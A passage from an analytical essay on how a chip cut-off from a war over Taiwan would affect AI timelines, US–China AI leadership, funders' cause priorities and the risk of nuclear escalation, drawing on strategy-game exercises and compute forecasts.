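Sosis is right about the omission, but correcting it would barely move an average forecast. Suppose the risk of a conflict is 5% a year, someone expects transformative AI in five years, and one conflict in three (an invented figure) leads to a long cut-off of advanced chips. The chance of a long cut-off before transformative AI arrives is then about 7.5%. If the cut-off delays AI by two years, the average arrival date moves by less than two months. The risk of conflict matters mainly because it adds about a 1 in 13 chance that AI arrives years later than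 expected, which an average date doesn't show.

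## Strategy games and rivalry analysis: who would lead in AI afterwards

A cut-off in the supply of advanced chips could delay AI for everyone and leave American companies ahead, or it could set them back so far that Chinese companies overtook them. If American companies stayed ahead, the main change would be a few more years without transformative AI. If China took the lead, its government would have the most influence over the technology, and the United States might go to great lengths to prevent that.

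### Intelligence Rising

In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams: the US and Chinese governments and two companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

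Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, anything from a visa scheme to a blockade, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", where basic advances unlock more powerful systems. Teams commit to their moves before seeing the others', and may keep some moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power, and rolls dice where the result is uncertain. Dice also help decide whether the most advanced AI is safe.

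In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese team invaded to take over TSMC's fabs. This set Western companies back significantly, because they could get chips only from plants elsewhere. In some games China restarted the captured fabs and gained compute. But the facilitators concluded that Taiwan usually did not decide the outcome. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the rivals trust each other less.

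The games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. Three people who had helped design the game also ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, many working or training in AI, and they were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The game makes advanced AI the main prize, so players have more reason to fight over chips than a government that must also protect its economy and its own survival. The facilitator decided whether captured fabs could run again, but it is doubtful that they could in reality.

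### The claim that the West would lose more

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age and argue that a nation's power may come to depend on how many of these chips it has. They want the US to make its own AI chips, partly to avoid the risks of relying on Taiwan. On this reasoning, an invasion would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI, because Western developers get nearly all their new chips through Taiwan while Huawei has its own supply chain.

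The claim is easiest to defend when it is about new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. For Huawei it estimates 880,000 in 2026, and about 1 million in 2028 if only Chinese companies supply its high-bandwidth memory. Without a war, America's lead in compute would therefore grow quickly. A cut-off would remove nearly all of Nvidia's output but leave much of Huawei's. (The 880,000 is almost double the figure derived earlier from Bloomberg's report, but still only about 2.5% of the extrapolated world total for 2026.)

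China would lose chips too, because many of those it uses come from abroad:

- Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was roughly a third of China's AI compute.
- A US rule of January 2026 could allow up to a million imports of chips like Nvidia's H200, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), from the think tank IFP. TIME cites reports that Chinese customs officials initially blocked them.
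- Huawei needs foreign memory for about a third of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, and its stockpile is due to run out that year.

Imported chips could become more important to China if Washington relaxed its export rules further. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad through the cloud, though the amount is unknown, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* A war would probably end that access too.

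The US also has about seven times as much installed AI compute as China. The gap is even wider between individual sites, and large sites matter most for training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site is projected to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

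Chinese developers would also have to rely on Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. After a cut-off, it would not be able to get new ones. Heavier use might help Huawei find and fix faults in its software, but that would take time.

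### One year and five years after a cut-off

The table gives a rough calculation of each country's compute stock, in millions of H100-equivalents, if a cut-off began at the end of 2026. It assumes a world stock of 50 million at that point and uses Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the US and 10% for China.

| Time since the cut-off | Western supply | Chinese supply | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
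| None | – | – | 36 | 5 |
| One year | Almost none | Low | 37 | 6 |
| Five years | Recovers | Low | 90 | 10 |
| Five years | Recovers | High | 90 | 41 |
| Five years | Almost none | Low | 42 | 10 |
| Five years | Almost none | High | 42 | 41 |

"Almost none" means the US gets 5% of its 2026 supply each year, or about 1.25 million. "Recovers" means its supply rises evenly from 5% in the first year to 81% in the fifth. China adds 1 million a year in the low case, and 1, 1, 4, 15 and 15 million over the five years in the high case. The 15 million is the midpoint of Epoch AI's optimistic estimate of 12 to 18 million for Huawei in 2030, and the 4 million is a guess.

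After one year the US would still have about six times as much compute as China. China could catch up after five years, but only if its memory industry expanded enormously and the West failed to replace Taiwan's output. Wear would then hurt China less than the US, because more of China's chips would be new. If a fifth of working chips failed each year, the last row would change to 16 million for the US and 32 million for China.

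The high case is unlikely in a war. Epoch AI's optimistic estimate assumes that the number of wafers China uses for high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and sanctions would make foreign chipmaking machines hard to replace. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says China has a serious chance of overtaking the US after 2030 even without a war, because it might master extreme ultraviolet lithography while American data centres run short of power. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

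Leadership in AI also depends on more than compute. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as level in AI models with the Group of Seven democracies and their partners, but consider the democracies dominant in chips and cloud computing. If Chinese developers can match American models with far less compute, even a modest narrowing of the compute gap might put them ahead.

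A chip shortage would do more damage to the rest of China's economy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to shocks in the supply of semiconductors of all kinds. Martin and colleagues concluded from their exercise on Taiwan's chips that the countries best able to withstand such a disruption would have the advantage in strategic competition. By that measure the US would be better placed, although Beijing could still protect AI from a wider slump by giving it priority for money and chips.

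The American lead would be more secure if the fighting stayed away from data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to deter rivals from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage their projects, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each attack would do more lasting harm during a cut-off than in normal times, because the owner of a wrecked data centre could not buy new chips. The US also has much of its compute in a few very large sites.

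A cut-off is therefore more likely to delay AI for everyone than to put China ahead, at least for the first few years. A change of leader would become more likely the longer the shortage lasted and the more damage American data centres suffered.

### Could war speed AI up?

Governments at war might put more money into AI, but that alone would achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project used 0.4% of US GDP. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, while spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. During a cut-off, extra money would mostly raise the price of existing chips until new fabs opened.

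Priority access to chips would make more difference. A government could order cloud companies to give frontier developers the chips that other customers use, though developers could get many of these anyway by paying more. It could also force rival developers to merge, which would be unlikely to happen through the market. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together had about 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI. If OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would take about 17 months to reach that combined total.

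A merged project could not use all of the companies' compute for research, because they have different kinds of chip in data centres far apart, and the armed forces would want some of the compute for intelligence, cyber operations and drones. In Intelligence Rising, Chinese teams could nationalise a company more easily than American teams, which usually settled for a partnership that left the company in charge of releasing the AI. If the real governments behaved the same way, China would be better at pooling its compute but would have far less than the United States.

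A war could also make developers less cautious. Skipping safety tests might let them release a finished system weeks or months sooner, but would not give them the compute to train a better one. In the games, no team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Real companies might be more careful, since the players faced no consequences.

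Mobilisation might recover up to about a year of lost progress, mostly by merging developers. That is less than the likely delay if the fabs were destroyed. Mobilisation could matter more if developers were already close to transformative AI when the war began, because the compute they gained from a merger might then be all they needed.

### Safety agreements and shared research

Even in games without a war, the US and China rarely agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI together. When they did, at least one party with significant research capacity usually broke the agreement. Success was most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and then signed a treaty with strict verification. A war would interrupt this process and might destroy any existing trust.

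Because the war would be about Taiwan, it would also make a later agreement harder. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that a good outcome often depends on the two governments guaranteeing each other's autonomy after transformative AI arrives. Otherwise the side that is behind may see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence and attack. They mention China's position on Taiwan as a possible obstacle to such guarantees. After a war over the island, each government would find it hard to believe the other's promise to respect its autonomy.

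AI safety research would probably become less open. In the games, teams sometimes kept safety work private because publishing it might reveal how capable their systems were, and some teams finished knowing much less about safety than others. Governments at war would have stronger reasons for secrecy. Chinese and American researchers might then repeat each other's work, or miss a danger that the other side had already found.

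A chip shortage would make it easier to check an agreement that relies on inspecting chips, because few new ones would be made and inspectors could concentrate on those already installed. They would still need access to the other side's data centres, which neither government is likely to grant while the two are fighting.

### More time for safety work, or less trust?

Several of the better outcomes in Intelligence Rising followed a decision to pause before AI reached human-level general ability, which gave researchers time to check that it was safe. A chip cut-off would delay every developer without requiring any of them to trust a rival. Researchers could use the time to study existing models, and governments, which usually fell behind the technology in the games, could update their rules.

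But the players who paused chose to do so for safety, while developers in a war would want to use every available chip to get ahead. In the facilitators' experience, military conflict never improved a game's ending. It tended to cause the loss of computing capacity, researchers and safety research, and to give teams a reason to rush.

Whether the extra time helps depends partly on how much safety work continues. Suppose transformative AI is T years away and a chip cut-off delays it by D years. Without the cut-off, researchers would do T years' worth of safety work. With it, they would do r × (T + D) years' worth, where r is their pace as a fraction of normal, so they do more safety work in total only if r is greater than T/(T + D). If transformative AI is four years away and the delay is two years, they must keep up more than two-thirds of their normal pace. If it is one year away and the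 delay is the same, they need more than a third.

Safety researchers need compute as well as time, and developers short of chips might cut safety research's share first. The extra time would be most useful if the fighting ended quickly but the fabs took years to rebuild, because the two governments could start talking again while chips were still scarce. A long blockade would be worse, since the shortage and the hostility would last equally long. Developers could then have new chips and untested ideas, but no agreement to stop them from racing.

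## Decision analysis: how these worlds change the weight of causes

A funder choosing causes today does not know whether chip exports from Taiwan will stop, or when transformative AI will arrive. The funder can estimate what an extra dollar to each cause would achieve in each possible future, then average across futures, giving likelier ones more weight.

### The rule and an example

The expected value of a cause is

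V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each p is the probability of one future, and each v is the value of one more unit of money for the cause if that future happens. The probabilities add up to 1. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research institute Forethought, applies the same rule and calls v "leverage".

The table applies the rule to nuclear risk reduction. All the figures are invented.

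| Future | Probability | Value of one more unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives early | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
| A Taiwan war makes AI late | 5% | 4 | 0.20 |
| AI is late for another reason | 35% | 2 | 0.70 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.50 |

If we remove the war's row and rescale the other two probabilities to add up to 100%, the total becomes (0.60 + 0.70) / 0.95, or 1.37. Including the war therefore makes nuclear work about a tenth more valuable. The next table shows how that increase changes with the probability of the war world and the value of nuclear work in it, while the other two futures keep their relative odds.

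| Probability of the war world | Nuclear work worth 2 there | Worth 4 | Worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.5% | +2% | +6% |
| 5% | +2% | +10% | +32% |
| 10% | +5% | +19% | +63% |
| 20% | +9% | +38% | +126% |

An increase of a tenth in a cause's value would not justify a large change in most budgets. Suppose each doubling of a cause's budget adds the same benefit, a common assumption about diminishing returns. A fund that gives 10% of its money to nuclear work should raise that share to about 10.9%, or by less if the war also made its other causes more valuable.

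Ordinary delays matter more than the war in this example, contributing 0.70 to the total compared with 0.20. A funder who ignored Taiwan but became 13 percentage points less confident that AI would come early would raise their estimate of the value of nuclear work by as much as if they had taken the war into account.

### The chance of a long cut-off before transformative AI

The 5% in the example needs checking against forecasts. A rough estimate is

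P = s × [1 − (1 − r)^(T − 1)]

Here r is the yearly chance of an attack or blockade, s is the share of those conflicts that lead to a long cut-off, and T is the number of years until transformative AI would otherwise arrive. The formula leaves out the final year because a cut-off that began then might delay AI by only a few months.

The forecasts of r reviewed earlier range from 2% to 12%. In June 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 15.5%, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). That is about 10% a year, though the market had less than $1 million in trades. iPress' *Китай малоймовірно нападе на Тайвань до 2028 року* reported on 1 October that US intelligence considers an attack before 2028 unlikely.

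The table uses the earlier invented figure of one in three for s. It bases T on Forethought's three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Transformative AI might come somewhat later than this automation. T is measured from October 2026.

| Yearly chance of conflict | AI by end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |
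| 5% | 0.4% | 12% | 20% |
| 12% | 1% | 22% | 30% |

If someone gives these dates probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, a 5% yearly risk of conflict implies a 6% chance of a long cut-off before transformative AI. Yearly risks of 2% and 12% imply chances of 3% and 11%. So the example's 5% chance of a long cut-off is reasonable for someone who expects AI early.

The chance that a long cut-off comes first is higher for people who expect AI later. In 2023, the judges of an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy gave a 10% to 45% chance that, by 2043, AI could do nearly all valuable work for what humans would cost, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Those forecasts imply a chance of 10% to 16% or more that a long cut-off comes first, again assuming a yearly risk of 5%. The judges made their forecasts before much of the recent progress in AI, so the 10% to 16% range is probably too high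 today.

The formula uses a constant risk of conflict, but AI rivalry might concentrate that risk in the last years before transformative AI, when a cut-off would cause less delay. Also, s may fall once companies can package AI chips in Arizona.

Other shocks could also delay AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 10% chance that a pandemic delays it past 2042 and a 5% chance that an economic depression does, compared with 30% for war. In the first table, these shocks belong with the other reasons for late AI. Work that is useful if AI is late for any reason is therefore a safer choice than work that is useful only after a war over Taiwan.

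### Value from the war and value from late AI

A war over Taiwan could make work on nuclear risk more valuable even without delaying AI. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares war between great powers to tobacco, which raises the risk of many diseases at once. Such a war could turn nuclear, speed up weapons development and end cooperation on other dangers.

*Great power conflict*, by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. It estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war in the next century will directly cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. The range is wide because the evidence is inconclusive. One statistical model of past wars implies a 1.5% chance of human extinction across 50 wars, but it extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than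 the Second World War. None of these estimates depends on what happens to chip factories.

In the first example, nuclear work is worth 1 unit if AI comes early and 4 if a Taiwan war makes it late. If the danger of the war accounts for 2 of the extra 3 units and the delay for 1, the delay adds 5% × 1, or 0.05, to the total of 1.5. That is about 3% of the total.

Even that is probably too much. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of the Forethought note, has an appendix with two researchers' guesses of the chance that, over roughly the next century, humanity avoids catastrophes other than AI takeover and extreme concentration of power.

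| AI research fully automated by end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 2035 | 96% | 97% |
| 2045 | 95% | 95.5% |

The risk therefore grows by 1 to 1.5 percentage points over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. If it grows evenly, a two-year delay adds 0.25 to 0.4 points to a risk of 1.5% to 3%. If the value of nuclear work rises in proportion to the risk, the delay makes it 8% to 25% more valuable in the war world and raises the overall total by less than 1%. The first researcher calls the numbers "illegible guesses", but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for the delay to matter much.

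So nearly all of the extra value comes from the war. A funder should count that value in every plausible war over Taiwan, including the short wars, omitted from the three-row table, that leave the fabs working and AI on schedule.

### Before, during and after a war

The value of a grant also depends on when the funder makes it. Suppose a fund can support other work worth 1.6 units in every future, more than the 1.5 for nuclear work. If it must commit now, it should choose the other work. But if it can wait to see whether a war starts, and nuclear grants made during the war are worth 3, then with a 5% chance of war the expected value of waiting is 95% × 1.6 + 5% × 3, or 1.67.

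That advantage disappears if postponing the other work reduces its value by more than about 5%. It also disappears if nuclear grants made during a war achieve little, for example because recipients need years to train specialists or win officials' trust. A funder should therefore hold back only money that would still be useful in an emergency.

Two of the five kinds of work that 80,000 Hours recommends clearly have to start early: building expertise in the most dangerous relationships between countries, such as that between the US and China, and making sure that crisis-management systems work before anyone needs them. Research on sanctions and deterrence could help both before and during a war. Money can also be valuable afterwards, because large wars reshape international institutions and there may be a short period when new rules are open to influence.

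Money reserved for a Taiwan war should be invested differently from money reserved for an AI boom. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously should expect returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times their investment. They argue for spending most of the money during the period of very rapid AI progress. A fund that held AI shares for this purpose could lose much of its value in a Taiwan war, just as demand for emergency grants rose. The wartime reserve should be in assets that do not depend on a supply of new chips.

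For funds that are not preparing for an emergency, a delay of two or three years would barely change how fast to spend. In a toy model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate for AI safety money is 5% a year if AI is a decade away, but nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year if AI is a century away. A funder would move far from one schedule toward the other only if the delay were much longer than the loss of Taiwan's chips is likely to cause.

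### Prevention and preparation

The multipliers in the first table measure how much one more unit of nuclear work achieves in each future. The value of preventing a war depends instead on how good or bad each future is, which the multipliers do not measure.

Suppose a war has a 5% chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units. A grant that cut the chance to 4.9% would reduce expected harm by 0.1 units, and so would a grant that cut the harm to 98 units without changing the chance. Both reduce expected harm by 2%, so a funder should target either the chance of war or the harm it would do, depending on which the same money can cut by a larger fraction.

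Prevention is the more crowded of the two. Thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on avoiding great-power war, according to 80,000 Hours, though few of them also understand the risks of advanced AI. Prevention can also backfire, since weapons or promises meant to deter Beijing might convince it to act sooner.

Preparing for a war over Taiwan is useful only if the war happens, unless the preparations also help in other emergencies. Preparation can also change the odds of war. For example, new chip plants in Arizona might do so by giving Washington less reason to defend Taiwan.

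### Should the lost delay count against preventing a war?

If a war would delay AI, preventing the war would also prevent the delay. Some people would see this as a drawback, because they think extra years would help researchers make AI safe.

The case for counting the delay's benefits is consistency. The expected-value rule includes every consequence, and a person who supports a deliberate pause because extra years are valuable cannot treat those years as worthless when a war or blockade causes them. Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027, assuming humanity avoids an AI takeover. It also thinks a takeover is less likely if AI comes later.

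Those benefits come largely from conditions that a war would not create. In Forethought's later scenarios, progress tends to be slow because each improvement is hard to make, so institutions get more warning and AI tools have years to spread through the economy and help people prepare. After a chip cut-off, AI tools would be scarce and expensive, and progress could jump when new chips arrived. Forethought also estimates that, even in peacetime, the future is worth less if AI arrives in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence.

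The harm from a war is much clearer. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a major great-power war by 2100 at 45%. Combined with its range for existential catastrophe, that implies a risk of very roughly 0.1% to 4% for each such war. To offset this risk alone, the delay would have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same number of percentage points. Someone who cared only about human survival might think the delay would easily exceed the bottom of that range. But the war could also make AI more dangerous, as the strategy games suggest, and it would kill many people even if it never threatened humanity's future.

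The delay could itself do harm. If transformative AI would cure diseases or end poverty, people who might otherwise have lived would die during the extra years.

Some objections do not depend on the size of these effects. Many people think it wrong to treat mass killing as a useful way to gain time. A funder known to see a war as advantageous would also lose the trust of officials in Taipei, Beijing and Washington. These are strong reasons never to obstruct efforts to keep the peace. They matter less for how to divide a budget, since a donor who buys mosquito nets instead of funding diplomacy wrongs no one.

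A funder who wants more time for safety work can support an agreement to slow AI and still try to prevent a war. An agreement could be reversed if it went badly, could leave researchers free to share safety work, and would not involve fighting. Preventing a war would also prevent the delay to AI that the war might cause. That belongs in the calculation, but the effect is small and could be good or bad, so it is a poor reason to give less to prevention.

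### Other causes

The next table applies the rule to other causes, using the same probabilities of 60%, 5% and 35%. The values are again invented. Each row has its own scale, so only the last column can be compared across causes.

| Cause | Early AI | Late AI after a Taiwan war | Late AI otherwise | Change from including the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk reduction | 1 | 4 | 2 | +10% |
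| Pandemic preparedness | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | +3% |
| Mosquito nets | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | +0.5% |
| Long-horizon research | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | +3% |
| AI safety | 1 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 1.2 | −1% to +2% |

Both the war and the delay would strengthen the case for **pandemic preparedness**. According to Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict*, a major war could leave people weaker and more exposed to disease, and tension alone reduces the cooperation needed to contain an outbreak. 80,000 Hours notes that Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A delay to AI would also mean more years without AI-designed vaccines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a yearly risk of about 1% for a pandemic like that of 1918. At that rate, a two-year delay would add about two percentage points to the chance that one strikes before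 those vaccines exist.

If borders closed, projects that rely on sharing virus samples or shipping vaccines between rival countries would achieve less, while stockpiles and local laboratories would become more useful. Pandemic preparedness would also be valuable if AI arrived early, because AI could make it easier to engineer a pandemic.

**Global health and development** includes work with very different time scales. Insecticide-treated nets, for example, last about three years, as a commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* points out, so AI has little effect on their value unless it transforms the world almost at once. A war would make recipients poorer, so each dollar of aid would help them more. If incomes in poor countries fell by about 10%, close to Bloomberg's estimate for world output in a US–China war, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional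 to income, each dollar would do about 11% more good. Disrupted shipping could cancel that out by making nets and medicines harder to deliver. Cuts to rich countries' aid budgets would raise the value of a donation by more than the fall in incomes would, because they would leave better projects unfunded.

Slower projects, such as reforming a school system, gain more from the delay to AI than from the increase in poverty. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* recommends that funders consider the arrival of advanced AI when they compare projects that bring benefits quickly with those that bring them slowly. A long cut-off of advanced chips would be a reason to move some money back towards slower projects.

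**Long-horizon research** here means work that needs a decade or more to produce results, such as founding a new scientific field. If AI arrives early, it might do the work better or make it irrelevant. Another commenter on the same essay suggested that transformative AI might reduce the value of work outside AI by 50% to 90%. The essay's authors replied that no single discount would fit every project, because AI could make some problems worse, which would raise the value of working on them now.

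Long-term research would still suffer in a war. Closed borders would split up international teams, universities would lose money, and projects that need large computers would compete for old chips. This research gains in the table only because early AI would reduce its value even more than a war would. A two-year delay to AI would not help a project that needs fifteen years, so the 0.8 is generous for the slowest work.

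**AI safety** could gain or lose. The money and number of researchers devoted to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, have grown by 10% to 25% a year, according to Forethought. Two more years at that pace would increase them by 21% to 56%. Forethought also thinks that money does most to prevent an AI takeover if AI is closer to ten years away than to two, because new organisations need time to grow and funders may be able to use AI systems to do research. But those systems would be expensive to run in a chip shortage.

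Forethought considers building up AI safety work in China more valuable if AI comes later, because that work takes many years and China is then more likely to lead. A war over Taiwan that delayed AI would make this work more important but also much harder, because it would damage links with Chinese researchers.

Many donors to AI safety hold shares in AI companies, and a war could wipe out much of their wealth. The field would have less money and be worse off overall, but the next grant could do more good because more good projects would lack funding. A donor whose money did not depend on the AI industry could then do unusually good work.

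## Nuclear risk reduction: evidence on escalation and on what lowers it

In the previous section's worked examples, a war over Taiwan made work on reducing nuclear risk more valuable mainly because the war could turn nuclear, while the resulting delay to AI added very little. How much funders should act on this depends on how a conventional war might escalate and whether anything they can fund would make escalation less likely.

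### Routes from a conventional war to nuclear use

A government that is losing a war may take extreme risks to stay in power, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. If China's leaders believed that a failed invasion would end Communist Party rule, they might use nuclear weapons to force a ceasefire, despite the risk of devastating retaliation. The United States could also use nuclear weapons first. It has never promised not to, and some American strategists have proposed using them against a Chinese landing fleet, according to *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024), the report on a series of nuclear war games by CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

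American forces might also hit Chinese nuclear weapons by accident. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and its command networks may serve both kinds of force. If the US destroyed missiles and command posts to win the conventional war, Chinese leaders might fear losing their nuclear weapons and use them while they still could. Chinese attacks on American early-warning satellites would be similarly dangerous. US officials have called such attacks a red line, but Chinese strategists answer that the same satellites help the US aim conventional weapons.

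Attacks on the Chinese mainland might provoke a nuclear response even if they hit no nuclear forces. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, warned that China would use nuclear weapons if the US struck the mainland during a war over Taiwan. Chinese officials quickly disowned the remark.

The fourth route is a misread warning. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launching its missiles when sensors detect an attack, before the warheads land. In a 2021 exercise, commanders told a Chinese missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and the battalion's leader ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. With so little time, a false alarm could lead to a real launch. Slower preparations might also be misread as the start of an attack, even if they were only a precaution, because Cancian estimates that China would need about a month to put its whole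 arsenal on alert and could not hide the work.

Most of these routes are more likely in an invasion than in a blockade. A blockading navy can withdraw without stranding tens of thousands of soldiers on the island, and Cancian considers nuclear use less likely in a blockade. A blockade that stopped chip exports for months might therefore add much less nuclear risk than an invasion that stopped them for just as long.

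### China's arsenal

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same figure, but two of the same researchers wrote its chapter on nuclear forces, so it adds little independent support. The latest official American count, in the Pentagon's report of December 2025, put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024.

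*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts 9,745 warheads in the world's military stockpiles, of which China holds about 6%. China has been adding missiles faster than warheads. It has built about 350 new silos in recent years, and DW reports that, in SIPRI's view, China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either Russia or the US by the turn of the decade.

The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The independent estimate rose by only about 20 warheads between March 2025 and July 2026, and at that pace China would need more than two decades to reach 1,000. Meeting the projection would therefore require a sharp acceleration, which Kristensen and colleagues think is feasible. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but would need to produce more to go far beyond that.

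American projections of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s. More recent forecasts have been too low, according to *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026), which quotes a former head of US Strategic Command as saying that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

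China keeps nearly all its warheads away from their launchers. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi, who has purged the leaders of the missile force, would hand warheads to the military in normal times. Storing warheads separately lowers the risk of an unauthorised or accidental launch in peacetime, but it would help less once a war had begun and crews had fitted the warheads to the missiles.

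### No first use

Beijing promises never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use them against countries that have none. Besides how China stores its weapons, defenders of the promise can point out that for decades it kept a small force suited mainly to retaliation, and that it has repeated the promise since its first nuclear test in 1964. Many of the China specialists in the CSIS–MIT games also thought Chinese leaders would find it abhorrent to use nuclear weapons on Taiwan, whose people they regard as compatriots.

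Sceptics doubt that China would keep its no-first-use promise if it were losing a war. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Chinese officials have also said privately that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit their nuclear forces. China's new silos and early-warning satellites are consistent with either view, since a country that planned only to retaliate would also want them. The analyst Tong Zhao thinks Beijing expanded its arsenal largely because it believed that apparent weakness invited American assertiveness, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*.

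No one can test the promise in peacetime. It probably makes a casual or early first strike less likely, but it is weak evidence about what leaders would do if they thought their own survival was at stake.

### The CSIS and MIT games

CSIS and MIT added nuclear weapons to the rules of CSIS's invasion games and ran the new game 15 times. The games were set in 2028 and had 85 players, divided into American, Japanese and Chinese teams. The players included military officers, former officials and scholars, and about half of the China teams had an expert on China. Each turn covered three and a half days. The organisers varied whether the US could strike mainland China and whether China had low-yield (less explosive) nuclear weapons.

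The players acted as military commanders, who could only recommend nuclear use to their national leaders. The organisers played those leaders and approved every recommendation because they wanted to study what happened next. The players did not know that the organisers would always approve.

At least one team used nuclear weapons to cause physical destruction in eight of the 15 games. A China team did so first in seven and an American team in one.

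| First use and day of the war | Reply | How the game ended |
|---|---|---|
| China, day 12: one weapon on Taiwan's leadership bunker | US later struck the city of Ningbo, after China threatened Japan | Attacks on cities |
| China, day 14: Taiwanese ground forces | US struck Chinese nuclear forces, then cities | Attacks on cities |
| China, day 21: about 50 weapons at US ships | US struck early-warning sites with conventional weapons | Attacks on cities |
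| China, day 15: air bases in Japan, targets on Taiwan | US struck missile sites, warhead stores and command posts | Ceasefire; China kept part of Taiwan |
| China, day 15: 19 low-yield weapons on ground forces | US accepted a ceasefire | China kept part of Taiwan |
| China, day 36: five high-yield weapons on ground forces | US accepted a ceasefire | China kept part of Taiwan |
| China, day 31: three high-yield weapons on ground forces | US used up to ten small weapons on Chinese troops on Taiwan | Return to the pre-war position |
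| US, day 8: over 1,000 warheads at Chinese nuclear forces | China struck the US, including Honolulu | China kept part of Taiwan |

The table leaves out weapons detonated high in the atmosphere, where the electromagnetic pulse disrupts electronics without killing anyone directly. China teams used these in several games, sometimes on the first day, and the war usually went on as before.

In all eight games where nuclear weapons were used, the side that used them first thought it was losing. Twelve China teams saw their invasion failing, typically in weeks three to five, when they could no longer ship enough supplies to the troops ashore. Seven of the 12 then used nuclear weapons. The American team that struck first was shaken by early losses (typically 270 aircraft and 20 ships for the US and Japan in the first week). But it had misjudged its position, and the organisers thought it would have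 recovered without nuclear weapons.

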